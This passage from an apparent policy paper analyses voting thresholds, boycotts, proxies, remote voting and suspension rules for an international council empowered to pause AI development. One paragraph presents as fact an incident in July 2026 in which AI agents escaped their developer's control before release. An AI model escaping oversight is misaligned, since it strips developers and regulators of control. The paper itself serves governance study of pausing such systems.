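| A leading AI power and five allies boycott a renewal; the other nine favour it and attend 80% of the time | 0% | 44% | 91% |
| All 15 favour a renewal, but eight small states attend only 60% of the time and the other seven 95% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
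| All 15 favour an immediate pause, and each has a 60% chance of voting within 24 hours | 40% | 79% | Pause starts without a vote |
| A developer's home government holds four proxies; the ten other members present favour a renewal by seven to three | Fails | Fails, 7 to 8 | Passes, 7 to 4 |

**A leading AI power boycotts.** If it stays away alone and the other 14 members agree, all three options usually work. The ten-vote option succeeds 87 percent of the time at 80 percent attendance. If five allies join the boycott, the ten-vote option always fails because only nine members remain, and those nine can barely form a quorum under the votes-cast option.

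The mixed option produces a valid renewal of the pause, but if the developer is in the boycotting country, only that country can enforce it. The other members could restrict chip exports or refuse to buy the developer's services, but these measures take time and may cost them more than they cost the boycotting country. The pause would then depend on whether the boycotting government wanted the council to survive. Similarly, when France boycotted the European Community in 1965, the other five members had to decide how badly they wanted it back.

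**Small states lack staff.** The shortage does little harm under any option when all members agree, but it matters much more when the small states disagree with the rest. Suppose all eight small states want to impose a new duty on developers and the other seven members oppose it. With full attendance, a simple majority would adopt it by eight to seven. At the attendance rates in the table, it would pass only 5 percent of the time. Also requiring at least six yes votes makes almost no difference, and under the ten-vote option the duty would fail even with full attendance. The small states need a reliable way to vote, because no threshold can fix this problem.

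Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that 118 of the 193 UN members, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The figure does not separate governments that lacked staff from those that were not invited, so it is not an attendance rate. But it suggests that many future members would join with little experience of these negotiations.

**An incident needs a decision within 24 hours.** In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped before the systems reached customers, so a council that voted only on the release of finished models would have had nothing to vote on. Even a council with wider powers could have responded only if somebody had reported the escape. A 24-hour deadline is of little use if the developer takes a week to tell the council, so developers should have to notify the chief inspector within hours.

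Of the three options, only the mixed one reliably produces a pause on this time scale. Its weakness is that a mistaken pause can be slow to lift. If every member wants to lift the pause and each has a 60 percent chance of voting within a day, they get the necessary eight votes 79 percent of the time, so about one mistaken pause in five would last longer than a day.

A council that did not trust one official to decide when to act could instead act once one side had a large enough lead. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) studied votes that arrive over time before a deadline and calculated how large a lead one side needs before it is safe to stop waiting. The necessary lead grows as more votes come in, until too few voters remain to overturn it, and shrinks to zero at the deadline.

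A version of the rule was tested on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on proposals. With an error tolerance of 2 percent, it would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, 15 days sooner than the network's own rule. The result would have differed in fewer than 2 percent of referendums.

This approach is riskier on a small council. Suppose, as Bhatt and colleagues do, that every possible level of support is equally likely beforehand. After four yes votes and no votes against, the chance that most of the 15 members are opposed is only 1.3 percent, so a 2 percent tolerance would allow the pause to begin. But the calculation assumes that early voters have the same opinions as late ones. Four allied governments with officials on call could vote within minutes, before anyone else had read the message. Requiring at least six yes votes would make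 that harder.

**A developer's home government holds several proxies.** Under the votes-cast option, its four proxies defeat the renewal by seven to eight, when it would otherwise have passed by seven to four. The mixed option prevents this because the home government may not hold any proxies. If the four absent members really oppose the renewal, they can defeat it by casting remote ballots. The proxies could still go to an ally of the home government, but the ally could use only one and would need instructions from the member that gave it.

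Under the ten-vote option, which also bans proxies, the renewal fails because seven votes are not enough. That outcome suits the home government just as well, and the government does not need any proxies to get it.

### Remedies for repeated absence

Four remedies could raise attendance or reduce the harm from absences. They address different causes of absence, and the major powers would probably not accept all four.

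Standing alternates are the cheapest option. If a member's representative attends 70 percent of meetings and an alternate is independently available for 70 percent of the rest, the member can vote 91 percent of the time. The chance of reaching a ten-vote threshold then rises from 72 percent to 99.9 percent if every member supports the measure. In practice, the same problem, such as a refused visa or a ministry that has sent no instructions, often keeps both people away. If half of the absences affect both, the chance is about 95 percent.

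Major powers have little reason to object to alternates, since they already have the staff and often send deputies. Small states may find it harder to supply an alternate than to get a seat. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, by Okolo and Raji (2026), notes that Fiji plans to develop a national AI framework by 2027 and that Pacific island states could gain from working together on AI. Several of these states could share a technical adviser who briefs all their delegates, but if they shared an alternate, one person might cast several votes.

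Secure remote voting helps more, because an official can vote from the capital. In the example with eight small states against seven other members, raising the small states' attendance from 60 to 90 percent increases their chance of winning from 5 to 55 percent. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online, but poor internet access is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because the council would need only one protected connection for each government.

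A cyberattack on the voting system is a more serious concern, because it could make many members absent at once, and a government might launch one to let a pause lapse. The treaty could extend any pause in force until the system works again, for up to three days. It would also need a backup voting method, such as a telephone vote by officials whose identities the secretariat can confirm.

The United States and China might accept remote voting in principle but refuse to rely on each other's equipment. Aarne and Petrie describe a solution for AI chips that could also work for a voting terminal. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Neither side could then falsify a vote alone. But either could build in a fault that made the device lock, so the backup would still be needed.

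Funding delegations directly addresses the shortage of staff. If the council paid for two officials from each of eight small states, at an assumed $250,000 per official per year, this would cost $4 million a year. Okolo and Raji argue that countries outside the dominant group should help to originate agreements instead of joining them after they are drafted. The money should therefore pay for people who work on proposals throughout the year, which would help much more than paying for travel to the final vote.

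The cost is small for a major power, but it might hesitate to pay for delegations that will vote against it. It might prefer to fund selected countries itself, which would give it influence over their votes. Paying for the officials from the council's regular budget, several years in advance, would reduce that influence, but they could still lose their funding if a large contributor fell into arrears.

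None of these remedies works when a government wants to be absent. Remote voting may even hurt a small state that stays away to avoid offending two larger powers, because it can no longer blame the journey or the workload. It can still abstain, but the abstention is recorded and may annoy both powers. A secret ballot would protect the state, but it would also hide from the public how governments voted on dangerous systems.

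Temporary loss of the vote is the only one of the four that weakens a boycott. Suppose the council suspends a member after three missed votes in a row and leaves it out of the denominator. If six of the fifteen members boycott, their suspension lowers a two-thirds majority from ten votes to six. If the other nine all support a measure and each has an 80 percent chance of attending, the chance of passing it rises from zero to 91 percent. The rule should restore the vote as soon as a member returns, because the aim is to get absent members to take part again.

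The same rule would suspend understaffed states first if it counted every absence equally. Since 1990, more than 60 countries have faced bans on voting at the UN because of arrears. Hug cites research by Coggins and Morse, who attribute a large share of absences from recorded General Assembly votes to this penalty. The AI council should offer a member an alternate, a remote connection and funding before suspending it. It should also apply the rule automatically, without the leeway that the UN committee has.

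A major power would almost certainly reject automatic suspension. Aarne and Petrie expect such states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, because other members could otherwise pass rules aimed at the chips or models that one country uses most. Under a ten-vote threshold, blocking takes six votes, so a power with one seat already needs five allies, and suspension would take away its own vote. The negotiators could exempt the founding powers, but the penalty would then apply to smaller members and not to the states most likely to boycott.

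By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and China have already accepted that an inspection can go ahead unless a council stops it. They might accept a short pause on similar terms if they kept control over a long one. The AI treaty could let its council renew a pause once by vote and let the developer's home government veto any further renewal. A pause could then last 37 days against that government's wishes. The veto should count only if the government casts it expressly, so that it could not end the pause just by staying away.

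If governments refuse any formal sanction, the council could still publish each member's attendance and voting record. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose regularly assessing countries' participation and linking the results to their international reputation, to discourage them from withdrawing. A major power can ignore a bad assessment. A small state with two diplomats may not deserve one, so the record should show whether an absent member had an alternate, a working connection and money for a delegation. A government that had all three and still missed six votes in a row could not easily attribute its absences to workload.
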